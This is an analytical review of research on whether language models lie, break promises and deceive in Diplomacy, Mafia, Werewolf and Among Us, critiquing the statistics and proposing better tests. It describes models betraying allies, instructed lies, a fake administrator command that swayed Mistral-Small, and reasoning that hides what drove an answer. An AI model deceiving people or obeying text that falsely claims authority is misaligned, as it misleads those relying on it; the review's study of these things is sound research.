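Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.5 with 84% agreement implies a p_e of 68%. Chance agreement would be that high if, for example, each judge gave one answer to 80% of the messages and the other answer to the remaining 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two such judges labelling at random would agree on 34 of the 50 messages on average. The real judges agreed on 42, which is 8 more than chance out of a possible 16 more.

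That is moderate agreement, as Duffy and colleagues say, but between copies of one model. If gpt-4o consistently mistakes suggestions for promises, all three copies will make the same mistake and kappa will not fall. The check also seems to cover only the first judge, because it used messages rather than pairs of promises and orders.

Other detectors tested on Diplomacy messages have raised many false alarms. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used a detector that converted messages into moves and compared them with the final orders. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. In *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small Llama model that judged messages directly called nearly half of them deceptive, while players in the human games that the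 study drew on had marked fewer than 5% of their own messages as lies. gpt-4o is probably a better judge than the small Llama model, but measuring how much better would require human labels.

### Do models weigh the cost of a promise?

All four models broke support and offence promises much more often than the other two types. Duffy and colleagues suggest this reflects "an emergent understanding of strategic cost", in which models make promises that are easy to keep and break those that would most limit their freedom. This is reasonable, since a unit that supports an ally can't do anything else that turn.

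However, two of the four models did not mainly make promises that are easy to keep. Kimi-K2's most common type of promise was offence, and it broke 62% of those promises. Mistral-Small most often promised support, which made up 35% of its promises, and it broke 76% of those support promises.

Mistakes in writing orders can also produce much of the pattern. Support orders are the hardest to write, and Duffy and colleagues found that Devstral-Small rarely used them and often got them wrong. The prompt doesn't list orders to support other powers, and an unusable order becomes a hold. The second judge is told to count a failure to provide promised support as a breach. A hold therefore breaks a promise of support but keeps a promise not to attack, whatever the model intended.

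Suppose a model means to keep every promise, but forgets 20% of its support promises by the time it writes its orders and gets 40% of the remaining orders wrong. (These figures are invented.) It would keep 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of its support promises, so the tracker would record a betrayal rate of 52% for an honest player. The actual rates were 66 to 76%, so errors on this scale would explain most but not all of the breaches.

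Errors are a weaker explanation for broken promises to attack, because attacks are ordinary moves and the prompt lists them. It may matter more that models often hold their units in place and that many plans for joint attacks are vague. Duffy and colleagues also report higher betrayal rates against immediate neighbours, whom they describe as natural early allies and later competitors. But a power can hardly attack or support anyone it can't reach, so promises to neighbours are also the easiest to break.

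A better test of whether models consider what they give up by keeping a promise would compare promises of the same type. Models that consider this should break a support promise more often when the unit would be more useful doing something else, such as defending a supply centre.

Kimi-K2's 49% rate for defence promises is harder to attribute to failed orders. A failed order can break a promise of protection by leaving a unit idle, but breaking a non-aggression pact takes a valid order against the other power. Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate was 19%, so the two models probably differ in how they treat such promises. Confidence in that difference depends on how many defence promises there were. They made up about one in eight of Kimi-K2's promises, but the published percentages don't include the count.

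### What separates deceit from error

The survey *AI Deception* (2023) divides an honest commitment into two parts, intending to keep a promise when making it and then keeping it. A betrayal rate measures only the second part. A player that breaks a promise may have lied, changed its plan, forgotten the promise or made a mistake in its order. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish these explanations.

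The first is a record of what the player intended before the talks. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, human players entered their planned moves before negotiating, and the researchers logged Cicero's planned moves. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues had players mark each of the 17,289 messages they sent as truthful or not.

Language models can record their intentions too. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models played six repeated games in which they wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had already planned more than 90% of their breaches in private. If the plans accurately record the models' intentions, few of those breaches were mistakes or late changes of mind. But these games had no map or order notation, unlike Diplomacy, so the models had far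 fewer ways to make mistakes.

In Diplomacy, part of this record comes from the summary each model writes for itself after negotiating. If a model plans in its summary to keep its word but then breaks it, it probably made an error in its orders. If it plans to break its word, it may have lied during the talks or changed its mind after hearing from another player, and only a record from before the talks could show which.

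The second kind of evidence is whether the model wrote a valid order, and whether a valid order was possible. A player sometimes promises support from a unit that can't reach the relevant province. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests for a similar failure outside games by checking whether an agent that makes a promise also makes the software call needed to fulfil it.

The third is gain. *Should I Trust You?* estimates it with Cicero's value function, u, which predicts how well a player will do if the players issue given orders. Suppose player j asks player i to make the moves â_i and promises to make the moves â_j in return. Without the deal, i would play a_i, and j may secretly plan to play a_j. The paper calculates three quantities:

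Bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

Switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

Edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

Bait is what i expects to gain by accepting, if j is sincere. Switch is what i loses if it accepts and j breaks its word. Edge is what j gains when i falls for the proposal. The researchers built a detector that combined these values with the text of the message, and 95% of the messages it flagged in human games were lies. None of the three values measures how much more j gets by breaking the promise than by keeping it, but the same function could give this difference as u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(â_i, â_j).

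Gaining from a broken promise does not prove deceit, because a mistake can turn out well. The model may not even have noticed that it was breaking its word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models playing one-round games did something other than what they had announced in about 57% of scenarios, and most models usually did so without saying that they were breaking a promise.

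The last kind of evidence is preparation over several turns. A player planning a betrayal needs units in position to attack, and often needs the victim's units to be where they can't defend. Among human players, the preparation can even show in their messages. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* found cues in the players' language that predicted an imminent betrayal better than the players themselves did.

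### One breach, four explanations

Suppose England holds Belgium and Germany wants to take it. France promises that its army in Burgundy will support a German attack from the Ruhr. The support never comes, the attack fails, and the tracker records a broken support promise.

The first evidence to check is the order France wrote before the harness corrected anything. France may have tried to support the attack but written an order that the game engine rejected, for example by naming a province that isn't on the map. If the retry failed too, the harness would have made the army hold, and the breach was an error. If France instead wrote a valid order to move from Burgundy into Munich, an empty German supply centre, the army was doing what the model told it to do.

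France gains a centre by taking Munich and little by helping Germany into Belgium, so it benefited from breaking its promise. The move is consistent with France having lied, but also with a player that noticed the empty centre at the last moment, or one that forgot its promise and took the nearest centre. Checking the notes and the earlier turns could show which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Plan before the talks | Note after the talks | Order written | Earlier turns |
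|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | Take Munich | Will not support Germany | Valid move to Munich | France urged Germany to leave Munich |
| Changed plan | Support Germany | Will take Munich after all | Valid move to Munich | No preparation |
| Forgetting | Support Germany | Promise missing | Valid move to Munich | No preparation |
| Incompetence | Support Germany | Will support Germany | Invalid, so the army holds | No preparation |

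Real records would be harder to interpret. France might have planned the attack, let Germany talk it out of the plan, promised its support sincerely, and then gone back to the first plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues count even an unannounced change of plan as deception, because the other player goes on acting on a false belief. That makes sense for judging whether Germany can rely on France, but judging whether France planned the betrayal requires separating lies from changes of mind, because only a lie supports a claim of planning over several turns.

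### The games without messages

In the full-press benchmark, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points. Duffy and colleagues noticed that the other powers stayed friendly towards o3 even when it had a large army, and wondered whether these good relations had made it reluctant to take territory from allies and so limited its score. They ran the same benchmark without messages, and o3's lead grew to 3.1 points.

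| Version | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Full-press | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| No-press | 3.1 | 0.021 |

The results don't show that messages made the difference, even though only one of the two leads is statistically significant. The full-press lead's p-value of 0.79 doesn't show that the true lead was zero. The 95% interval for that lead runs from about −4 to +5.5 points, which easily includes the other lead of 3.1.

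The right comparison is between the two leads, which differ by 2.45 points. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.5 points for the full-press lead and 1.3 for the no-press lead. If the two sets of games are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 1.3²), or about 2.8 points. The difference is smaller than its standard error, and its p-value is about 0.4. The experiment gives very little reason to think that removing messages changed o3's lead.

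Even a clear change in the lead could have several causes. Friendship may have restrained o3, but messages may also have helped Kimi-K2, whose threats won concessions from Devstral-Small. To tell these apart, we would need to know whether o3's score rose or Kimi-K2's fell without messages.

Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. The friendly labels came from the other powers, but a reluctance to attack allies would depend on how o3 saw them. As models gained supply centres, they increasingly rated the other powers as enemies, and Claude Opus 4 is the only exception that Duffy and colleagues name. So when o3 held many centres, it probably didn't see its neighbours as allies to be spared.

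Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by replaying a saved position in which o3 has a weak neighbour. They would change only the neighbour's label in o3's prompt, from "ally" to "neutral", and count how often o3 attacks under each label.

### Kimi-K2 and stronger opponents

Duffy and colleagues report that Kimi-K2 bullied weak models but showed restraint against strong ones. In their preprint, they said this suggested "sophisticated opponent modeling", but they dropped the word "sophisticated" in the published version.

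Two games illustrate the contrast. In one, Kimi-K2 played France and threatened, then invaded, Devstral-Small's Italy. In the other, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and gave Constantinople to o3's Russia in return for a ceasefire, but Russia kept attacking. When Turkey had only a fleet left, o3 asked it to disband the fleet in exchange for an honourable exit. Kimi-K2 agreed and passed on information about Italy as a parting gift.

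These games differed in more than the opponent's skill. Kimi-K2 was strong and making threats in the first, but under attack and receiving threats in the second. A model that bullies when it is ahead and pleads when it is behind would behave this way without any view of who it was playing. So would a model that tends to give in to firm demands. The printed prompts identify opponents only by country, so Kimi-K2 would have had to infer o3's strength from its play and messages.

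Turkey's surrender was also bad play. Duffy and colleagues call the deal objectively poor and say Turkey could have defended itself. If Kimi-K2 had modelled o3 accurately, it should have expected the attacks to continue.

A test would keep the position fixed and vary only what Kimi-K2 can learn about Russia. Researchers could save the position from autumn 1903 and prepare two order histories that both lead to it, one in which Russia coordinates its attacks well and one in which it blunders. They could then word Russia's demand for Constantinople as either a threat or a polite request, and run each of the four combinations 120 times.

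| What drives the reply | Threat from a Russia that blunders | Polite request from a capable Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey's own position | Same reply in both | Same reply in both |
| The tone of the message | Gives in more | Gives in less |
| The opponent's skill | Gives in less | Gives in more |

If Kimi-K2 gave in more often to the capable Russia when the wording was the same, it would be using evidence about its opponent. If the history made no difference, the claim of opponent modelling would lose most of its support.

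Models can also differ before they have had a chance to learn about an opponent. In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie*, some models treated announcements as binding by default and others treated them as non-binding, and this difference produced first-round gaps in payoff.

### Why a model might refuse to betray

Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* attributes Claude's refusal to betray anyone to "collaborative instincts" that it could not abandon even when survival required deception. The relationship labels fit this description, because Claude Opus 4 did not turn against the other powers as it grew. But the labels and the peaceful play may both come from the same habit of being agreeable, so together they are not much stronger evidence than either alone.

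Honesty alone would not explain the refusal to attack allies. An honest player can tell an ally that their pact is over and then attack, or avoid promises it may want to break. A player that never attacks a friend must have some other reason, such as a dislike of conflict or a failure to see the opportunity.

Keeping promises can also be good strategy. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied artificial agents that could agree on joint plans in Diplomacy. Agents that broke agreements gained an advantage over the others, but a much smaller one when the others were inclined to punish them. A player that stays loyal among opponents who punish betrayal may therefore be playing well, though this doesn't fit Every's account of Claude staying peaceful when it was certain to lose.

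To test whether weak play explains why a model doesn't attack its ally, researchers could give it the same position and ask it to advise another player on the strongest move. If it never suggests attacking the ally, it probably failed to identify that option in its own game too. If it suggests the attack but doesn't make it as a player, the cause is something other than a lack of skill.

How far the refusal extends matters more than whether that something is a value or a product of training, because a model gets whatever values it has from training. The prompts in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tell models that both sides are expected to use messages to raise their own scores. If adding one such sentence made Claude betray its allies, its earlier refusal probably came from misjudging what the game allowed. If it still refused, researchers could increase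 what it would lose by refusing, from one supply centre to the whole game, and then try other games. Testing other games matters because Shi and colleagues found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another.

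## Reading negotiation transcripts and private reasoning

Tracking promises uses only a small part of a transcript. The messages also show how a model negotiates, and the other players' replies and orders may show whether its messages had any effect. Neither shows why the model sent a message or made a move, so readers turn to its private notes, which often read as if the model were admitting its real motives.

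### Eight tactics

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* is the most detailed study of negotiating style, though it looks mainly at people. It covers 4,000 games from the website WebDiplomacy and used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to label every message for eight tactics. On a sample of 128 messages, the model's labels agreed moderately well with those of three of the researchers, and better than crowd workers' labels did.

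The researchers then compared how often players used each tactic in a year with how many supply centres they gained that year. All eight correlations were positive, but none was large. Talk about game moves had the highest correlation, 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains.

| Tactic | Correlation with yearly gain | Coefficient after allowing for length |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing game moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
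| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information about others | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologising | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Paying compliments | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

The last column shows how much the length of the messages matters. A player who writes forty sentences is more likely to include a compliment, a reason and an apology than one who writes four, so anything that goes with writing a lot will also go with all eight tactics. Once the researchers allowed for length, four of the tactics had negative coefficients, and apologies and compliments had practically none. (The two columns use different units, and the regression also lets each tactic's effect vary with length, so only the change of sign is easy to interpret.)

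The researchers also trained programs to predict gains from the tactics and the length of the messages. These programs were right about 61% of the time, compared with the researchers' baseline of 50%. However, the published error rates imply that only about 46% of the cases were gains, so always guessing "no gain" would be right about 54% of the time. The programs improved on that by about seven percentage points.

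A player's position is a second confounder. A power with eight units and four neighbours has more to discuss than one with a single army left, and it's better placed to gain centres. To allow for this, the researchers compared eventual winners with randomly chosen losers when both held the same number of centres. With five centres, winners used about 20 tactics a year and losers used 12.5. With nine or more, the difference was no longer significant on their main test.

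Winners therefore negotiated more in the middle of the game than other players with the same number of centres. But this comparison counts tactics, so it still partly measures how much people wrote. One power with five centres can also be in much more trouble than another, and a player who has given up tends to stop writing.

### How models sound beside people

To compare models with people, the researchers took 1,000 negotiations from the human games and had three models each write a reply to the last message. They calculated how often each tactic appeared per sentence, averaged the results into a profile of eight numbers, and measured the distance between each model's profile and the human one. Magistral, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, was closest. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 was furthest, especially in how it discussed moves and shared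 information. All three models used reassurance and personal thoughts less than people did.

In a separate vocabulary count, words about credibility, commitment and social relations scored 0.32 in the human messages, compared with about 0.45 for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama, 0.5 for Magistral and 0.63 for the R1 imitator. The models' messages often mentioned alliances and shared goals, and rarely included jokes or teasing.

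Further training on human messages brought the models' tactics closer to people's. The researchers didn't test whether this helped the models win more games, and each model wrote only single replies, so we can't tell from the gap between models and people whether sounding human is an advantage. A model might also negotiate well in a style no person would use.

Duffy and colleagues also measured how aggressive each model's style was, using a small program that recognises emotions in text. Over 20 games per model, Qwen3 became more aggressive as games went on, Kimi-K2 started high and levelled off, and Gemini-2.5-Flash and Mistral-Small stayed calm. In three of the four models, aggression rose as relations with the other powers worsened, with correlations as strong as −0.93.

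These strong correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because relations between powers usually get worse over a game of Diplomacy, and anything else that rises over the years will correlate with that decline whether or not one causes the other. An emotion detector may also rate a friendly proposal to crush Austria together as hostile because its subject calls for violent words.

### Persuading Mistral-Small

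It is hard to judge from a transcript whether a message changed what the listener did. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* includes an example from the human games. Turkey, which had betrayed Russia earlier, suggested that Russia attack Moscow and Warsaw, and Russia's next orders were to attack both. The researchers present this as successful persuasion. But in the same round Russia had asked Turkey to support an attack on Moscow, so it may have wanted to attack there anyway. To find out, we would need Russia's plans from before the talks.

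Duffy and colleagues avoided this problem with a controlled experiment. They saved a position from spring 1920 in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships in a single phase of negotiation. Mistral-Small played all six listeners. The researchers tried six methods, with 20 trials of each for every model that played Turkey:

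- reason
- a sincere apology
- a lie
- an appeal to empathy
- an appeal to fairness
- a fake command, dressed up as an order from an administrator

A trial succeeded with a listener if that power raised Turkey's label from "enemy" by any amount. The fake command succeeded 31% of the time and lies 11%. Apologies and lies did much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which achieved very little. According to the caption of the results chart, the fake command succeeded about as often as the best ordinary method. That is hard to reconcile with 31% against 11% unless apologies did much better than lies or the chart averages the results differently. When the command worked, though, it shifted the labels more than twice as much.

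The paper describes no control condition in which Turkey sent whatever messages it liked, but the three weak methods can partly serve as one. If listeners often softened towards Turkey for no particular reason, appeals to fairness would have appeared to succeed too.

An instructed lie can show that a model can write a message that persuades a particular listener. GPT-4.1-mini could hardly do this without the fake command, while Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did best. Since the models had the same instructions, position and listener, this is reasonable evidence that they differ in skill at persuading Mistral-Small.

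The prompt told the models to lie, so the result isn't evidence that any of them tends to lie. The experiment stopped after one phase of talk, so it doesn't show long-term planning either. It also doesn't show that the listeners would have acted differently, since Mistral-Small might have changed Turkey's label from "enemy" to "unfriendly" and then attacked with the same armies. Counting attacks on Turkey in the next set of orders would have been a better measure, and comparing each lie with an honest offer of the same length would have shown whether the falsehood made the difference.

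The fake command is even weaker evidence of deceit, because the prompt presented it to the model playing Turkey as a real secret command that recipients would obey. Duffy and colleagues rightly see the 31% as a warning about systems in which models exchange messages, but the weakness was in the recipient, which obeyed text claiming authority.

### Hard to detect in Mafia

Games with hidden roles give players a reason to lie, so researchers don't have to ask them to. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared models with people at Mafia, also called Werewolf. They ran 35 games in which GPT-4o played all ten roles, two of them mafia, and chose when to speak. The human games, 28 in total, were played by people recruited online. Another model, GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript up to a given day, with the roles of voted-out players removed, and guessed who the two mafia were.

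| Result over all transcripts | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one mafia player | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Found at least one by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Found both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Found both by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The figures don't support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that the models deceive better than people do. The averages come from 35 GPT-4o games and 28 human games, which were cut off at different days to produce 111 and 87 transcripts. Even if all these transcripts were independent, a gap this large in how often the detector found at least one mafia player would arise by chance about 37% of the time. Part of the gap also comes from the human games being slightly smaller, which makes guessing easier. Among games that reached a fourth day, the detector did better on the models than on the people, though there were only 17 such games.

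The transcripts also differ greatly in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged six, and a typical GPT-4o game contained nearly 70 times as much text. Kao and colleagues doubt that this confused the detector, because its accuracy rose as it received more days of play. But accuracy could also have risen because a detector has fewer suspects on later days. The mafia kill only innocent players at night, so by the third day two players are known to be innocent. A random guess among the other eight finds at least one mafia player 46% of the time, compared with 38% among all ten.

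Even a clear result would not show whether the models had planned to deceive anyone. If every player, guilty or innocent, wrote the same long analysis of who had been quiet, no detector could find the mafia, even though the mafia players had done nothing clever. Something like this may have happened on the first day, when the detector found at least one mafia player in 31% of GPT-4o games, no better than guessing. Kao and colleagues count everything a mafia player says as a lie, so their method cannot distinguish a false alibi from ordinary chatter.

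To test deceptive skill more fairly, researchers could save a game position and have the model write a message from it twice, once as mafia and once as a bystander. If the messages are similar, the model is hard to detect because its role has little effect on how it talks. If the mafia message contains a false story that fits what the other players have seen, the model has at least adapted its account to its audience.

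### Vagueness in *Among Us*

For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, a hidden-role game in which crewmates complete tasks on a map while one or more impostors kill them off. Meta's Llama 3.2 played every role, in groups of four to eight. Google's Gemini then sorted the players' utterances by type of deception. It labelled 91.2% as equivocation (vague or noncommittal talk), 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment. The rest were missing or unclear.

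On this evidence, Milkowski and Weninger call the impostors strategic misleaders who prefer ambiguity to outright lies. But their categories include none for honest statements, and a crewmate who says "I was near Storage but didn't see much" may be telling the truth. The 91% therefore can't be the share of talk that was meant to mislead. Milkowski and Weninger also note that ambiguous language can result from how developers train models, without any intent to mislead.

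Equivocation rose with the number of players voted out (a correlation of 0.57), which the researchers interpret as a response to suspicion. The amount of talk is a likely confounder here too, because every vote follows a meeting at which all survivors speak, so games with more ejections contain more utterances of every kind. The number of impostors and the number of successful ejections predicted who won, but none of the types of deception did.

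Llama 3.2's vagueness also doesn't seem to be typical of language models. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of *Among Us* inside the 3D game Minecraft, where players can see one another move. Some of the best models won as impostors by telling outright lies, such as false alibis, while others won mainly by acting like crewmates, for instance by pretending to work on a task. Such acting distinguished winners from losers more clearly than anything the players said, and a record of the conversation alone would not have shown it.

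Ahn and colleagues also varied the harness while keeping the model fixed. Over 192 games with two models, they changed the memory, planning steps, reflection after meetings and prompt, and found that each could raise the impostors' win rate. One version of the prompt taught deceptive tactics with worked examples. When they limited impostors to what they could see in front of them, the impostors made no kills in ten games. How deceptive a model looks in *Among Us* therefore depends partly on how much of the map the harness shows it.

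### Asking the speaker

One way around these problems is to ask the players. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) ran 100 eight-player games of Werewolf, each with four ordinary villagers and two werewolves. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players rated how suspicious it sounded.

| Role | Statements | Labelled deceptive by the speaker |
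|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 74 | 56 (76%) |
| Seer | 61 | 45 (74%) |
| Villager | 150 | 107 (71%) |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 (69%) |

Villagers have little reason to lie, but they called their own statements deceptive almost as often as werewolves did. The difference is well within chance, so the label doesn't identify which players are lying. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers hedge and leave things out, which may partly account for the result. A model playing a game about deception may also tend to say yes when asked whether it was deceptive.

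That undermines the results on detection too, because Agarwal and colleagues treat these labels as the truth. They report that observers were right 72% of the time when they flagged a statement as deceptive. But speakers had labelled about 70% of all statements deceptive, so an observer who flagged statements at random would have done almost as well. The observers' suspicions also matched the players' actual roles poorly. On average, they found the seer and the doctor, who are on the villagers' side, more suspicious than the werewolves.

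The paper's figures also conflict, so I would not rely on any single number. Its abstract gives the share of turns in which werewolves deceived as 31% rather than 76%, and the number of statements as 7,320, while the table by role has 324. The paper doesn't name the model that played.

### Whether a note explains the move

The private notes in AI Diplomacy seem more trustworthy than WOLF's labels, because the model writes them before it acts. The prompt for orders includes the model's summary of the talks and requires it to explain its reasoning again before listing its moves.

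Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it describes what led to the answer. Writing the reasons before the answer makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. A model may already be likely to make a certain move, because of a phrase in the prompt or because it made the same move last turn, and then write reasons that fit.

In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. A model's diary in a game of Diplomacy could similarly give good reasons for an order without mentioning that the model had copied it from the turn before.

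A model's written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to reach an answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) makes this point by distinguishing reasoning that only justifies an answer from reasoning that does the computation. In Diplomacy, a model probably has to write out some steps to coordinate ten units that must support one another, so those steps are likely to affect its orders. But it can decide to break a promise without writing anything, so its notes about tactics may be better evidence than its notes about motives, which are the ones people quote.

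The best-known example is Kimi-K2's invasion of Italy as France. Duffy and colleagues say that its diary shows calculated aggression. In the entry they print, Kimi-K2 writes that the army in Tuscany threatens Italy and that taking Rome would disrupt the south and prepare further expansion. It doesn't mention the deal that had put the army there, or any earlier intention to break it. The entry is equally consistent with a plan made two years earlier and with Kimi-K2 noticing an undefended city in 1908.

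Reasoning models such as o3 think at length before they write their answer, and OpenAI doesn't publish the text of o3's thinking in full. The "reasoning" that the harness records from o3 is part of the answer, so the model writes it after much of the thinking is over.

Even when a model's private notes match its actions, the notes may not have caused them. In the most deceptive conditions of *When Agents Lie*, models planned nearly all their breaches in private, but the same habit or line in the prompt could have produced both the plan and the breach. Payne and Alloui-Cros have somewhat better evidence of causation from a match in which Gemini miscalculated the number of rounds and then played as if its answer were right.

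Notes are still useful for finding things to test. When Kao and colleagues read the reasoning of a mafia player called Finley, they found that it had mistaken the night-time kill for the daytime vote because the prompts used similar words for both. They changed the wording to "lynch" and "kill". Without the notes, a reader might have thought Finley's choice of victim was cunning. Their detector's notes show that detailed reasoning can also be wrong. It gave five detailed reasons for accusing two players, one of whom was innocent. One reason was that the innocent player had accused and voted against the other, even though a mafia partner would rarely do that.

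### Editing a note and replaying the turn

Researchers can test directly whether a note causes a move by changing the note. Suppose France writes in its summary that Germany's army will leave Munich this turn, so France will take Munich. Researchers could alter the summary, replay the turn with everything else unchanged, and compare the orders that follow from each version.

If researchers replace the conclusion in the note with "France will support Germany" and the model playing France obeys, they have shown only that a model follows text in its prompt. Changing the reason and leaving the conclusion alone reveals more. If the note now says that Germany's army will stay in Munich, a lone attack will fail, and a model that uses its reasons should take that into account.

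| Change to France's note | Its reasons guide the move | It follows the stated conclusion | The note has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, new wording | Attacks as often | Attacks as often | Attacks as often |
| Germany will stay in Munich | Attacks less | Attacks as often | Attacks as often |
| France will support Germany | Could go either way | Attacks less | Attacks as often |

Researchers can do the same with the reasoning in the order prompt by supplying an altered version and letting the model continue from it. This is easiest with open models, which they can run themselves.

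### Predicting the other players' orders

Another test asks the model what its rivals will do. Before writing its own orders, it gives a probability for each order a rival unit might receive, and researchers score the forecast once the orders are known. A common method is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors:

Brier score = Σ (p_k − o_k)²

Here p_k is the probability the model gives to order k, and o_k is 1 if the unit received that order and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a German army a 70% chance of holding, 20% of moving to Burgundy and 10% of moving to the Ruhr. If the army holds, the model scores 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. A model that gave each order a one-third chance would have scored 0.67.

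The forecasts need a tougher comparison than equal chances, though. Many small models hold with more than half their units, so "every unit holds" would be a decent forecast against them, and so would "every unit repeats its last order". A model has to beat both forecasts to show that it models its opponents. If it forecasts better with the messages than without them, it's also learning something from the negotiation.

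Researchers could then check whether the model's own orders make sense given its forecasts. A model that forecasts that the army will stay in Munich and attacks alone anyway isn't using its forecast. Researchers should ask for the forecasts in a separate copy of the position, since asking might make the model reason more about its rivals than it normally would.

Neither Duffy and colleagues nor the studies of Mafia, the text version of *Among Us* and WOLF report either of these tests. WOLF comes closest to the forecasting test, but its players judged past statements instead of predicting moves, and the answers it scored them against were unreliable. Ahn and colleagues come closest to editing notes. They replaced a plain record of recent events with a running file of beliefs about each player, and the choice of memory affected how often impostors won. This shows that the kind of notes a model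 keeps can affect who wins, but not that any single note led to a kill. Such tests are already possible in Diplomacy, because the harness stores every summary and can replay a saved phase with little compute.

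## Comparing general models with Cicero

When a language model plays Diplomacy, researchers have to infer from its notes and orders whether it plans. With Cicero, an agent that researchers at Meta built for full-press Diplomacy, they can look at the design, in which a language model writes the messages and a separate program chooses the moves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported that Cicero did better than most of the people it played. Its results therefore show how well an agent of known design can play the game.

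### Predicting the other players

Cicero begins each turn by predicting everyone's orders. A model trained to imitate people reads the board, the recent moves and Cicero's conversation with a given player, and estimates how likely that player is to issue each set of orders. Imitation alone is unreliable, partly because such a model can learn accidental links between what people wrote and what they did. Cicero corrects the estimates with an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that players want a good result but don't stray far from normal human play. For one player, the corrected prediction has this form:

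probability of a ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the imitation model's probability for the set of orders a, and Q(a) is how well the player is expected to do with those orders. λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose England has promised to leave the English Channel. The imitation model gives an 80% chance that England leaves and a 20% chance that it attacks, and attacking would be worth 0.05 more to England. The predicted chance of an attack rises to 29% with λ at 0.1, and to 75% with λ at 0.02. Cicero gives a broken promise a higher probability when the player would gain more by breaking it, and doesn't separately judge whether the message is a lie.

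Other players can also agree on joint moves in private conversations that Cicero has no access to. To allow for this, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of everyone's orders and gives more weight to combinations whose orders tend to occur together. It then picks the orders that do best against these predictions, slightly favoring orders that fit its own conversations.

Cicero judges which orders are best using a value function, which estimates how well each player will finish. It learned this function by playing against itself. Meta's researchers had found earlier that an agent trained only through self-play was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played poorly with several people, because it had never learned their conventions. They therefore used piKL during self-play as well, to keep Cicero's play close to human behaviour.

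Cicero searches only over orders for the current turn and uses its value function to account for later turns. This counts as planning in Carlsmith's sense because Cicero chooses orders for their expected outcomes, but it does not work out a campaign for the next three years.

### Turning moves into messages

The planner passes its chosen moves as "intents" to the dialogue model, which has 2.7 billion parameters and puts them into words. The intents include Cicero's planned orders for this turn and its preferred orders for the recipient. Cicero selects the recipient's orders from those the recipient might plausibly issue, choosing the ones that help Cicero most. For example, if Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the message may ask for that support.

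Meta had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included dialogue, with about 12.9 million messages in total. The dialogue model had learned from internet text before it trained on this data. Players don't label their messages with intents, so the researchers trained another model to infer them, using only situations in which the players seemed truthful. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), they set the dialogue model to imitate the style of roughly the top 20% of players and gave it messages by Diplomacy experts as examples for its opening message.

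The intents improved Cicero's messages. Experts judged messages in 126 situations and found 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a version that saw neither the board nor the intents. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages as notably high quality, compared with 21% for the other version.

Filters then remove bad messages. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and they caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter drops messages that would make the intended orders seem less likely, and a third drops those that would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as a message telling an enemy where Cicero will attack. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest plan when time runs out.

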